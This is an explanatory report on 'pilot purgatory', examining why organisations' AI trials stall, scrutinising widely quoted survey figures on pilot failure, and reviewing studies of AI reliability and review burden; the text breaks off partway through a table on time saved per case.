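# Pilot purgatory: why AI trials stall and what evidence deployment needs

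## What is pilot purgatory, and what is a pilot supposed to decide?

Pilot purgatory is the state of a pilot that an organisation has neither moved into production nor cancelled. The phrase comes from late-2010s writing about factories. People now also use it when a hospital, ministry or company tries an AI system on a small scale, gets fairly encouraging results, and then makes no decision. Much of the disagreement about how often pilots stall arises because people use the related terms loosely.

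A proof of concept is a short test of whether a system can do a task at all, usually on selected data. A pilot is a trial of a system in real work, limited in size and time, and meant to inform a decision about wider use. Production means routine use in real work, with the organisation relying on the result. Scaling means extending a system from its first sites or users to most of those it could serve. A system can be in production without being scaled, since it may run at one branch for years and never reach the others.

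### Four ways a pilot can end

A hypothetical insurer handles household claims in twenty offices. It has bought an AI assistant that reads a claim file, checks it against the policy and drafts a decision with a proposed payment. For the proof of concept, the insurer's technical staff pick 200 closed claims with legible documents and compare the assistant's drafts with the original decisions of the adjusters, the employees who settle claims. The drafts match those decisions in 180 cases. The assistant can evidently do the task, at least on claims selected for their legible documents.

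In the pilot that follows, twelve adjusters in one office use the assistant on every new water-damage claim for six months, and an adjuster checks and signs each draft. The head of claims then has to decide whether the other nineteen offices should use it too.

If claims move faster and mistakes do not increase, the insurer puts the assistant into production and starts to scale it. If the drafts are good for burst pipes but poor whenever two policies overlap, the insurer redesigns: it restricts the assistant to simple claims, asks the vendor for changes and runs a second test with a new end date. If the adjusters spend as long checking drafts as they once spent writing them, the insurer cancels.

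The remaining possibility is that the six months end without a decision. An internal report describes the results as promising, the vendor extends the licence at a discount, and two years later the same twelve adjusters are still the only ones using the tool.

Only this last ending is purgatory. The cancelled pilot did its job, even though people often call it a failure. The insurer learned that the assistant saves no time and stopped paying for it. In the pilot left running, the assistant may be good, but the insurer has spent money without reaching a decision.

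It is not always clear whether a pilot is in purgatory. Every pilot is undecided in its first months, so purgatory can begin only after the planned end date. If nobody set one, there is no obvious day to start counting from. Some pilots lapse when a grant runs out. They are not in purgatory because they have stopped, but nobody weighed their results either.

### From pilotitis to pilot purgatory

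Complaints about stalled pilots are older than the phrase "pilot purgatory". Between about 2005 and 2010, as mobile phones spread, aid agencies and researchers started large numbers of small projects in mobile health, or mHealth, such as text messages reminding patients to take their medicine. *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health* (Labrique, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2018) describes many of these as proofs of concept whose organisers wanted to show that an idea was feasible and gave little thought to what came after. Going from hundreds of users to millions takes technical capacity, steady money and the ability to exchange data with other systems (interoperability). Health workers called the problem of stalled projects "pilotitis". *Curing Pilot-itis for mHealth* (Samarthya-Howard, 2016) defines it as "the inability to break out of pilot stage" and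 reports that the word came up frequently at an mHealth summit in South Africa in May 2012.

Uganda became the standard example of stalled pilots. *Fending Off ‘Pilotitis’ in Global Tech* (Wilson, 2016) reports that as many as 80 non-governmental organisations were testing mHealth programmes there at once, without meaningful coordination, and that the Ministry of Health could not keep up with their requests for support. *Scaling Up mHealth* (Tomlinson, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 23 of 36 Ugandan initiatives in 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot phase.

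In January 2012 the ministry halted mHealth projects, though accounts differ on how complete the halt was. Barteit, Jahn and colleagues (2019), in *E-Learning for Medical Education in Sub-Saharan Africa and Low-Resource Settings*, describe a directive that stopped all national mHealth initiatives while the ministry developed technical standards. The Ugandan writer James Zere describes a moratorium on new projects, subject to administrative approval. Zere's account fits better with what followed, because the ministry did let a handful of projects through. Some people defended the halt at the time, including McCann (2012) in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*. *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment* reports that lifting the halt required, among other things, a policy that all the parties could accept. In January 2015 the ministry was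 still holding a workshop on the policy's priorities.

To get approval, a project had to show interoperability, sustainability, and conformity with the ministry's existing laws and data requirements, according to *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017). One system that qualified was mTrac, which health workers use to send weekly reports on disease and drug stocks by text message. It began as a pilot in two districts in 2009 and 2010. By March 2012 it ran in some 1,000 facilities in 28 districts, and a year later in every government health facility in all 112 districts. Its designers had built it around the ministry's reporting forms from the start, and international donors paid most of the initial US$4.5 million.

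In February 2013, as mTrac was reaching its last districts, Tomlinson and colleagues argued for a very different standard. They wanted countries to roll out an mHealth intervention only once it had two high-quality trials under favourable conditions, two more under ordinary conditions, research showing that the people delivering it could do so as designed, and information on its costs. They knew of no mHealth intervention that met this standard.

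So mTrac went national because it met the ministry's test of fitting with everything else the government ran, even though it failed Tomlinson and colleagues' test of whether it made anyone healthier. Both tests are needed. A November 2026 review, *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, attributes the success of systems that reached national scale to government ownership, simple technology and a good fit with existing reporting, but cautions that scale does not guarantee impact.

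American health start-ups had a similar complaint by the mid-2010s. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, described "death by pilot", in which hospitals readily agreed to test new products, often without paying, and some even charged the start-up. A hospital that runs a pilot on these terms loses little if it never decides whether to adopt the product.

The phrase that caught on, "pilot purgatory", came from manufacturing. Francisco Betti, who ran the World Economic Forum's advanced-manufacturing programme, traced it to 2018 in an interview for the World Economic Forum (2022). That year, Helena Leurent of the Forum and Enno de Boer and Diego Hernandez Diaz of the consultancy McKinsey wrote *How the Fourth Industrial Revolution will transform production*, an article republished by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. They defined pilot purgatory as the state in which pilots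 "last for extended periods of time" and companies do not go on to scale up "viable technologies", and put about 70% of the production industry in it.

The 70% figure is less reliable than its later use suggests. *Five Steps to Get Out of Pilot Purgatory* (de Boer, 2018) gave a finer breakdown in August 2018, with a little over four in ten companies stuck, three in ten yet to start, and three in ten scaling up. The 70% therefore seems to combine the first two groups, which means it includes companies that had not started a pilot. De Boer's figures for duration fit the idea of purgatory better, with 84% of companies in pilot mode for more than a year and 28% for more than two.

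The word "viable" in the definition also assumes that the technology deserved to be scaled, which is what a pilot is supposed to find out. McKinsey also used the term in a second sense in *How digital manufacturing can escape ‘pilot purgatory’*, where companies are in purgatory when they have "significant activity under way" but see no meaningful gain in profit. By that definition, an insurer could install its claims assistant in all twenty offices and still be in purgatory if the assistant added nothing to profit. The plainer definition, neither in production nor cancelled, leaves open whether the system is any good.

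Pilotitis describes a whole field or country with too many small projects and too few large ones, including projects that ended when their funding did, whereas pilot purgatory describes a single pilot. Writers on AI now use both terms. Joseph (2026), in *From pilot to policy*, applies "pilotitis" to health AI in Brazil, India and several African countries, where a hospital may run a system for a year with outside support before the servers go offline. Southwick (2026), in *Why hospitals must avoid ‘pilot purgatory’*, applies the manufacturing term "pilot purgatory" to hospitals adding new technology, including AI, and reports that some in the sector now argue against pilots altogether.

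### What a pilot buys

An organisation runs a pilot to get information for a decision, and the value of that information can be estimated. Suppose that deploying the claims assistant everywhere would gain the insurer £2 million if it works well and lose £3 million if it does not, and that the head of claims thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Deploying it untested has an expected value of ½ × 2 − ½ × 3, or minus £0.5 million, so the insurer would do better not to deploy it, which has a value of zero. A pilot that showed for certain whether the assistant works well would let the insurer deploy it only if it does, for an expected value of ½ × 2, or £1 million. A perfect pilot is therefore worth up to £1 million, and a real one is worth less because its results can mislead.

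That value depends on somebody acting on the answer. If the insurer would keep the assistant in one office whatever the pilot showed, it has paid for information that is worth nothing.

To get usable information, the insurer first needs a baseline, a measurement of how the work went without the AI system. Settling a water-damage claim in nine days is an improvement if the pilot office used to take eleven, but the AI system may not be the cause if a mild winter has brought every other office down to nine as well. Huang and colleagues report that shortages of a key malaria medicine fell from 25% to 14% over the eighteen months after the mTrac reporting system was introduced. Without comparison districts that lacked mTrac, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the system and how much to other changes in drug supply.

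The insurer also needs to set an exit rule before the pilot starts, specifying which results lead to deployment, redesign or cancellation. For example, the insurer might agree to decide on 30 September. It would deploy the system if the typical settlement time had fallen by at least a fifth and customers disputed no more decisions than before, redesign it if only one of these conditions held, and cancel it if neither did. Southwick similarly advises hospitals to settle measures of success, timelines and trigger events before launch. A rule written after the pilot is much weaker, because everyone then knows which threshold would give the answer they want.

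An exit rule applies to one pilot, while an evidence standard is a wider agreement on what must be shown, and how, before a system is deployed. The head of claims may be satisfied with faster settlements, while the legal department wants to know whether the assistant refuses more claims from some postcodes than others, and the regulator wants a record of how the assistant reached each draft. If they have never agreed on a common list of required evidence, the pilot can meet its exit rule and still persuade nobody outside the claims department.

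Another question is liability allocation, or how law, contracts and insurance determine who pays when a system causes harm. Suppose the assistant drafts a wrong refusal, a hurried adjuster signs it, and a family spends the winter in a flooded house. The insurer, the vendor and the insurer's own insurers could each have to pay part of the cost. The exposure is small enough to ignore with twelve adjusters, but when twenty offices use the assistant, somebody has to settle who would pay, even if the pilot went well.

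Even a well-run pilot, with a baseline and an exit rule, measures the system under trial conditions. The twelve adjusters may be volunteers who can phone the vendor's engineer for help. Adjusters in the other offices will have had less training, and some will sign drafts without reading them. Medical researchers call a benefit under favourable conditions efficacy and a benefit in ordinary use effectiveness, which is why Tomlinson and colleagues asked for two trials of each. Lorn, Chhon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare in Cambodia* that medical AI with good technical performance under controlled conditions does not necessarily improve patients' outcomes in routine care. The November 2026 review of African health systems found that the evidence for AI there consists mainly of accuracy studies, which answer the question of a proof of concept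 but not that of a pilot.

### Rival explanations of stalling

Stalled pilots look much alike from the outside. The insurer has twelve adjusters, one office and no date for a decision, and at least six different causes could have led to that.

One explanation for stalled pilots is missing evidence. Nobody agreed beforehand what would justify deployment, so no result can justify it. *iCHECK-DH* (Perrin Franck, Babington-Ashaye and colleagues, 2023) puts insufficient evidence of effectiveness or value first among the reasons that digital health projects stay small. But the evidence may exist and not reach the people deciding. *Pilot-itis*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, reports that some donors and governments at the 2012 summit said there was still no proof that mHealth worked, while specialists at the World Bank and the World Health Organization pointed to rigorously evaluated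 successes. Participants in the summit's leadership forum agreed that the bigger problem was that nobody was bringing the existing evidence together. If missing evidence is the main cause, pilots should move faster where there is an accepted standard of evidence.

If unsettled liability causes pilots to stall, stalls should be more common where mistakes are expensive, and become less so once a law, contract or insurance policy specifies who pays. Joseph lists unresolved responsibility for diagnostic errors as a barrier, alongside donor funding, poor infrastructure, distrust and fragmented politics, but does not try to measure how much each contributes.

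The people in de Boer's survey mostly cited more mundane reasons: too few resources, too little knowledge, and investments in scaling up that were hard to justify. Part of the problem is cost, since a pilot can run on a grant or a discount, whereas production needs a permanent budget. Another part is organisational inertia, where the system works and is funded but nobody changes how the work gets done. De Boer describes a client whose software for predicting machine breakdowns worked as intended, but whose maintenance crew could not bring themselves to replace a part that still had a 10% chance of lasting a few more months. De Boer's emphasis on mindsets deserves some caution, because a McKinsey partner has a commercial interest in selling organisational change.

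Calling stalled systems "viable" rules out weak technology as an explanation by definition. But perhaps many of them are not good enough, and the managers responsible would rather leave a pilot undecided than announce that it failed. If so, better systems should reach deployment without any change in standards or law.

The last candidate is sensible waiting, where delay is better than an immediate decision because the system is improving or the choice would be hard to reverse. A pilot prolonged for this reason still counts as purgatory under the definition, since it is neither in production nor cancelled, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a problem to fix.

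## How many AI pilots stall, and how good are the numbers?

Nobody has measured how many AI pilots are in purgatory. Some widely quoted surveys count pilots that never reached production, without separating cancelled pilots from stalled ones. Others count companies that have scaled AI, which reveals little about what happened to individual pilots. The most famous figure, that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, is also the least reliable.

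### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). The report is from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The figure spread through *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), an article in the business magazine Fortune, under a headline that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. *MIT report* describes 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. But *The GenAI Divide* lists 52 interviews, 153 survey responses collected at four industry conferences, and a review of about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, all from the first half of 2025.

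The 95% figure comes from data on custom tools, meaning systems that a company builds or buys for a specific task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had got one into production. The remaining 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four (5 ÷ 20) got a tool into production.

In August 2025, Raynovich's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* quoted Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who had read the MIT NANDA report several times and still could not work out where its 95% figure came from. Werbach called on the group to release its full data or retract the report.

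The corrected figure, one pilot in four, also needs a caveat because the funnel counts organisations, so a company that succeeded with one of its ten pilots would count as a success. The interviewers asked each company how many pilots it had launched since January 2024 and how many of those were now deployed at scale. The answers would give a much better measure of how many pilots stall, but Challapally and colleagues did not publish them.

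A second funnel covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Half of the organisations had piloted one and 40% had implemented one, a success rate of about four in five, which could have supported a positive headline.

Even the 5% is very uncertain. Challapally and colleagues do not give the sample size behind each stage of the funnel. If the figure rests on the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations, as Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2026. Suppose it was three. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with three successes in 52:

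- If the true rate were 16%, a random sample of 52 organisations would contain three successes or fewer only about one time in forty.
- If the true rate were 1.2%, a sample would contain three successes or more equally rarely.

The interval therefore runs from roughly 1% to 16%. The success rate among organisations that ran a pilot is even less certain, because 20% of 52 is about ten organisations, and three successes in ten are compatible with true rates from about 7% to 65%. Both ranges assume a random sample, but these organisations were the ones willing to talk about their AI projects, and nobody knows whether such organisations do better or worse than the rest.

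It is also unclear what counted as success. In a note to the funnel, Challapally and colleagues define it as a tool that users or executives have described as "causing a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". In their appendix, success is deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and they looked for a financial return six months after the pilot. In their summary, they describe the 5% in one place as the tools that reached production and in another as the pilots "extracting millions in value". A tool that reached production but only broke even would meet some of these definitions but not others.

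Wiblin considers this test extremely demanding, because company software often takes years to affect profits. The wording supports that view, but the evidence required was slight. A remark from an executive or a user was enough, with no published baseline to check it against. A tool could also pass on reported productivity alone, so Wiblin's summary that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit" overstates their success.

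The authors also had an interest in their conclusion. They blame stalled pilots on a "learning gap", meaning that most AI tools do not remember feedback or adapt to how a company works. They recommend agentic systems with memory, preferably developed with an outside vendor, and name NANDA's own framework among the technologies that will decide which vendors succeed. According to Wiblin, two of the four authors work on agent frameworks at MIT, a third is a Microsoft product manager who works on agents, and the fourth founded a start-up that is commercialising them. The report does not disclose these interests.

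None of this makes the diagnosis wrong, but their own data do not clearly favour it. When they asked executives and users to rate the obstacles to scaling, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concern about the quality of the AI's output came second. Those answers fit organisational inertia and weak technology at least as well as a lack of memory. (Raynovich has an interest too. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, is building a research service around a database of more than 130 companies' AI projects, chosen for their success, and Raynovich admits that this selection creates a bias.)

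The advice to buy rather than build rests on similarly limited data. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for tools built in-house. If both rates were right, the overall rate would lie between them, well above one in four. But the column in their table is headed "% of Deployments", which suggests that 67% is instead the share of successful deployments that came from partnerships. Three successes, two bought and one built, would produce that split. Estrada added another error by reporting that in-house tools succeed only a third as often as purchased ones, when the stated rates make it half.

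The study still supports some modest conclusions. In early 2025, the companies interviewed found general chatbots much easier to adopt than custom tools. Most that looked into custom tools never piloted one. Large firms took nine months or more to go from pilot to full implementation, while the quickest mid-sized firms took about 90 days. These findings concern the AI systems of 2024 and early 2025, which were far weaker than those on sale at the end of 2026. The study also cannot show how many pilots were in purgatory, because the 15% of organisations that piloted a custom tool without success could include some that cancelled, others that were still testing, and others that used the tool daily with unremarkable results.

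### What the larger surveys asked

Several firms have surveyed many more companies. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) asked about abandoned projects, and Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) asked about projects that reached production. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) and the research firm Gartner (2026) asked how far each organisation as a whole had got with AI. *Harnessing Enterprise Value*, from the venture capital firm Madrona, asked 150 senior decision-makers a question about pilots.

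| Survey | When and whom | What respondents estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | Oct–Nov 2024; 1,006 IT and business staff in North America and Europe | Share of proof-of-concept projects abandoned before production | 46% at the average firm; 42% of firms abandoned most |
| Deloitte | Aug–Sept 2025; 3,235 leaders in 24 countries | Share of AI experiments moved into production | 25% of respondents answered 40% or more |
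| Madrona | 2026; 150 decision-makers | Share of pilots converted to production in 12 months | 83% converted fewer than half |
| Gartner | Jan–Apr 2026; 1,303 respondents at firms with revenue of at least $50 million | How widely the organisation uses AI | 22% had scaled it across several business units or become "AI-first" |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026; 1,719 respondents | The organisation's phase of AI use | 44% of AI users scaling, up from 38% |

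S&P Global's figures are the most quoted after the 95%. S&P asked respondents to estimate what percentage of AI projects in proof of concept their organisation abandoned before production, and the average answer was 46%. The share of companies abandoning most of their projects rose from 17% in a survey of late 2023 to 42% a year later, a change far larger than the margin of error of about three points. These results describe 2024, though people usually date them to 2025. S&P's technology research arm, 451 Research, published them in January 2025 in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*.

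A May 2025 summary by S&P Global (2025) also changed the wording, describing the 46% as projects scrapped "between proof of concept and broad adoption". Broad adoption means scaling, but the survey question was only about production.

The 46% is also an average across companies, which can differ greatly from the share of all projects that were abandoned. If one company tries two projects and drops both, while another tries 98 and drops none, the company average is 50%, although only 2% of all projects were dropped.

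In the same survey, the share of AI-investing organisations using generative AI across the organisation rose from 13% to 27%, and the share using it in particular departments rose from 28% to 33%. Deployment therefore rose along with abandonment, as one would expect if companies were trying many more things. This makes the jump in abandonment from 17% to 42% look less like a collapse. S&P Global's own explanation is that companies were rushing.

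Deloitte asked leaders to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments, including pilots and test cases, had moved into production. A quarter of the leaders answered 40% or more, which does not mean that 25% of pilots reach production. The average would be 10% if that quarter had deployed exactly 40% of their experiments and everyone else none, and nearly 55% if that quarter had deployed all of theirs and everyone else just under 40%. The published figure is compatible with anything in between. Every organisation in the sample already had at least one AI system in daily use, so the survey left out companies that had tried AI and got nowhere.

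The same arithmetic on Madrona's figures gives a narrower range. More than a third of its respondents converted fewer than one pilot in four, 83% converted fewer than half, and only 1% converted more than three-quarters, so the average conversion rate was between about a fifth and just under a half. The advisory firm ISG reported in 2025 that 31% of the AI use cases it studied were in production. S&P Global found that the average firm abandoned 46% of its projects, so at most 54% could have reached production, and probably fewer, since some of the remaining projects would have been stuck.

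These figures are compatible, although they look contradictory in headlines. If between a fifth and a half of AI pilots reach production at a typical company, then S&P Global, Deloitte, Madrona and ISG could all be roughly right, and so could the one-in-four figure implied by the NANDA funnel. This range is loose and built from managers' guesses about their own employers, but it is well above 5%. Nobody can tell from these surveys whether AI is unusually prone to stalling, because they lack a matching figure for ordinary software projects.

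Tinkoff and colleagues instead measured which phase a whole organisation had reached. Among organisations using AI, the share still experimenting fell from 32% to 22% in a year, while the share piloting rose from 30% to 34% and the share scaling rose from 38% to 44%. Organisations are progressing, but a company can count as scaling because of one successful chatbot while a dozen other pilots remain undecided. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 54% of organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion were scaling AI, compared with a third of smaller ones. In the NANDA report, Challapally and colleagues found that big firms ran the most pilots and converted the lowest share of them. The two findings may differ because a company that starts many pilots can count as scaling even if it converts few of them.

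Gartner's figure for the same year is 22%, half of McKinsey's 44%. Gartner counted organisations that had successfully scaled AI across several business units or taken an AI-first approach, while McKinsey's respondents only had to report that scaling was under way. McKinsey's figure also covers only organisations that use AI.

At the other extreme, VentureBeat reported that, according to the software review platform G2, nearly 60% of companies have AI agents in production and fewer than 2% of agents fail once deployed. That failure rate excludes pilots that stalled before deployment.

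Most of these organisations profit from the problem they describe. McKinsey, Deloitte, Gartner and ISG sell advice on technology, and companies have more reason to buy it when few pilots reach production. Deloitte repeats its 25% figure in promotional material on scaling AI agents, where it introduces advice on redesigning work. S&P Global sells research, and Madrona invests in start-ups that want to know why customers are slow to sign. This does not show that anyone distorted the answers, but it does affect which questions they ask, and none of them has much reason to ask whether a company was right to stop a pilot.

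### Did Gartner's forecast come true?

Forecasts often circulate alongside survey results. Spanforge's web page on AI project failure lists S&P Global's survey in its references, directly above a July 2024 Gartner forecast that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025.

The deadline for Gartner's 30% forecast has passed, but it is still hard to tell whether the forecast was right. S&P Global's average of 46% in late 2024 was well above 30%, but it covered AI projects of every kind. About a year later, S&P's researchers asked about initiatives started in the previous twelve months. In an article on the energy industry, S&P Global (2026) gives an average termination rate of 26% across the whole survey. That is close to Gartner's number, but it also covers all kinds of AI and leaves out older projects, which have had more time to be abandoned.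 It may also include systems that companies switched off after deploying them, as the energy figures do.

One survey found abandonment well above Gartner's forecast, and another found it slightly below. Gartner was right that abandonment would be common, but these surveys can't verify the 30% figure because none of them followed individual projects. Checking it would have required listing generative AI projects at the proof-of-concept stage in 2024 and following them to the end of 2025.

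The 46% and 26% figures come from different questions, so the fall does not show that AI projects have become much more successful either. The earlier question covered projects in proof of concept, whenever they began, and the later one covered initiatives less than a year old.

### Cancelled, stalled or merely young

S&P Global's 2026 survey comes closest to measuring pilot purgatory because it separates terminated initiatives from deployed ones. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that respondents classed 37% of the past year's initiatives as live and delivering value. Another 26% were terminated, leaving about 37% that were neither. De Lima and colleagues write that many projects were "stuck in development or partial deployment".

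Among initiatives less than a year old, the share in purgatory is probably well below the remaining 37%. That 37% includes initiatives that began a month before the survey and systems that are fully live but have yet to deliver any value. In S&P Global's podcast *Next in Tech*, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) describe a "clogged project pipeline" in which many initiatives remain in limited deployment. Some of those will already be in production at a single site. The survey gives no figure for older pilots, where purgatory is most likely.

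The proportions also vary by industry. Energy companies had deployed 37% of their initiatives, the same as the overall figure, but had terminated 34%, including 9% that they decommissioned after deployment. The remaining 29% were undecided, compared with 37% overall. Energy companies did worse than average by the usual count of failures because they cancelled more initiatives, but they may have done better at reaching a decision on their pilots.

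A company that never cancels a pilot is either testing only safe ideas or ignoring the results. Gartner found that companies which constantly track returns, and regularly reallocate or discontinue weak projects, reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. Its low performers did not know the rate of return on 29% of theirs. Stopping projects therefore doesn't seem to be a sign of a company in trouble. The link with higher returns need not be causal, since better-run companies probably do many things well, and dropping weak projects can by itself raise the average of the rest.

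The share of AI pilots that stall depends heavily on the definition of "stalled". Suppose a bank starts 40 pilots in one year, all due to end by December. By the following June, it has put 12 into production, cancelled 16, and redesigned 4 with a new end date. The other 8 have passed their end date without a decision. Two of the 12 systems in production have had a marked effect on profits.

| What someone counts | Pilots | Share of 40 |
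|---|---|---|
| In purgatory | 8 | 20% |
| In production | 12 | 30% |
| Abandoned before production | 16 | 40% |
| Not in production | 28 | 70% |
| No marked effect on profits | 38 | 95% |

Every row is accurate, but only the first shows how many pilots are stuck. A reporter could present any of the last three as the bank's failure rate.

To fill in that first row, a real organisation would need to record every pilot from the day it starts, including its start date, planned end date, exit rule, and the date and content of any decision that followed. The purgatory rate is then the share of pilots past their planned end date that still have no decision. For pilots with no planned end date, the organisation could set a default of, say, twelve months and report them separately, because a missing end date is a warning sign.

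The same record would show how long decisions take. If half of a company's pilots reach a decision within three months of their end date and nearly all do within a year, the company's process is slow. If a fifth still have no decision after two years, those pilots are probably in purgatory. The standard methods for this kind of data are called survival analysis. Statisticians developed them for medical studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. An undecided pilot counts as taking at least as long as it has waited so far, so nobody has to guess how it will turn out.

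The record needs to begin when the pilot does, because a manager who answers a survey from memory will recall the pilot that reached every branch and the one that ended in an argument, but may well forget the one that continues with twelve licence holders in one office. De Boer's 2018 survey of manufacturers at least asked about duration, but its figures also describe companies rather than individual pilots, and some of those companies may have been running one short pilot after another.

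The NANDA interviewers collected nearly the right data by asking about pilots launched and deployed. If they had also asked each company how many pilots it had stopped and how many were past their planned end date, they could have published a rough purgatory rate for 52 organisations.

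## What does a successful pilot fail to prove?

Suppose the insurer's pilot goes well. Over six months the twelve adjusters handle 500 water-damage claims with the assistant, settle them a fifth faster than before, and find no serious failure. The head of claims now has a good reason to deploy. But nobody has put the same claim through the assistant twice, and 500 claims are too few to reliably expose a failure that happens once in several thousand. The pilot office may also have been an easier setting than the others, and the vendor may replace the underlying model next spring.

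### Passing once and passing every time

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tried to measure how many AI systems that look ready in a demonstration would be fit for daily use in a regulated financial firm. Ahuja, an independent researcher, gave language models six kinds of paperwork:

- copying twelve fields from a fund's offering document into a form
- screening names against a reference list of 36 entries, with near-misses such as "Ltd" for "Limited"
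- checking whether a closing balance follows from the opening balance and a log of 15 to 24 transactions, and finding the discrepancy if it does not (reconciliation)
- classifying a client under the EU's investment rules
- summarising a long filing, with a source for every important claim
- comparing fees and liquidity terms across four funds' filings

Ahuja tested four models, two closed commercial ones and two with weights that anyone can download, and set each up in three ways. The plain version simply did the task. The second version also had to cite the passage behind each answer, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document did not support an answer. The third did all this and then checked its own output against the source. With six tasks, this made 72 combinations. Ahuja ran each one three times and scored 5,093 elements of output, such as a single field in a form.

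Each combination then faced two tests. It passed the demonstration bar if it got everything right in one run on one case. To pass the production bar, it had to meet four criteria across all cases and runs. Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration bar and 32 passed the production bar. The other 25, or 44% of those that would have impressed a steering committee, failed for these reasons:

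| Criterion | Requirement | Failed | Failed on this alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 99% of elements correct | 22 | 2 |
| Reproducibility | Same input gives same output | 8 | 3 |
| Groundedness | At least 95% of cited passages exist in the source | 6 | 0 |
| Detectability | Confidence score of at least 0.70 | 15 | 0 |

The detectability score measures how well a system's stated confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the probability that the system was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

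Wrong answers were still the main problem, contributing to 22 of the 25 failures. Much of the gap between the two bars therefore comes from judging accuracy on a single case. Ahuja accepts this and makes the narrower claim that accuracy alone does not predict whether a system is ready for production. Three combinations were accurate enough but gave different answers to the same input.

Reconciliation shows how misleading a demonstration can be. One of the downloadable models got 93% of elements right across the six tasks, but only 32% in reconciliation. When asked whether a balance reconciled, it did about as well as guessing, and it found the correct discrepancy far less often. A committee that watched it answer the yes-or-no question on one case would have had an even chance of seeing it succeed, even though a finance department that needed the amount would have got mostly wrong figures.

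The results were worse on real documents. Ahuja generated the paperwork for the first four tasks with a script, so the correct answers were known exactly. Two-thirds of the 48 combinations in those tasks passed the production bar. The last two tasks used real filings, and none of their 24 combinations passed, usually because the stated confidence was uninformative. Those two tasks were also more open-ended, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the documents.

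The thresholds are one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs, and a firm that could accept 97% accuracy might pass more systems. The sample is also small, with four models and three runs. One answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja noticed only because the result looked implausible. An insurer that scores its pilot against adjusters' past decisions risks the same errors.

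The demonstration standard is also lower than a proper pilot's. A committee that watches the assistant handle one claim has seen something closer to a proof of concept, while six months of real claims would expose most accuracy problems. The 44% therefore probably overstates what a pilot like the insurer's would miss. But the insurer would learn nothing about reproducibility from that pilot, because the assistant would handle each claim only once.

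Larger experiments confirm that reproducibility is a problem. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, including car insurance claims, giving each model twenty attempts at every task. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, but it succeeded all twenty times on only 47.5% of tasks. If each attempt had the same 66.5% chance of success, twenty successes in a row would be almost impossible (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). So the model must have been dependable on roughly half of the tasks and failed sometimes or always on the rest. This would help an insurer that could tell in advance which claims the model handles dependably.

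A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but every time on only 11%. A vendor who chose which attempt to show could demonstrate success on nearly nine tasks in ten.

Newer models do better on simple questions, but their accuracy still drops when they have to be right repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, compared with 91% for people who tried one version of each question. When those models had to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each, their average fell to 86%, though employers may not get perfect consistency from their staff either.

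Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared 15 models released over about two years to mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving a system from pilot to production. They would set lower minimums for a system whose output a person checks than for one that acts alone, so the decision to deploy also depends on how much work the checking takes.

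### How checking eats the savings

Review burden is the share of a system's output that a person must still check. To estimate it, Ahuja assumed that a reviewer starts with the answers the system is least confident about and stops once no more than 1% of all elements would still be wrong. Ahuja chose the cut-off for stopping on half of the cases and applied it to the other half, much as a firm would set it during a pilot and then use it on new work.

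The plain systems had a review burden of 100% because they gave no confidence estimates, so reviewers had no basis for skipping anything. Systems that cited sources and gave confidence estimates cut the burden to 49%, though they were no more accurate. Adding the self-check reduced it to 44% but roughly doubled the running time.

Errors stayed within the 1% limit at these lower burdens in only 17 of 20 combinations for the systems that cited sources, and in 16 of 20 for those that also checked themselves. That difference of one combination is too small to justify describing only the self-checking systems as failing to hold the limit, as Ahuja does.

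The effect on savings depends on how long a check takes. Suppose an adjuster needs 20 minutes to write a decision from scratch and 12 minutes to check the assistant's draft. Checking every draft saves 20 − 12, or 8 minutes a case. Checking 49% of drafts takes an average of 0.49 × 12, or about 6 minutes a case, and so saves about 14. If a check takes 18 minutes because the adjuster has to reread most of the file, checking every draft saves 2 minutes a case and checking 49% saves about 11.

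| Minutes saved per case | 12-minute check | 18-minute check |
|---|---|---|
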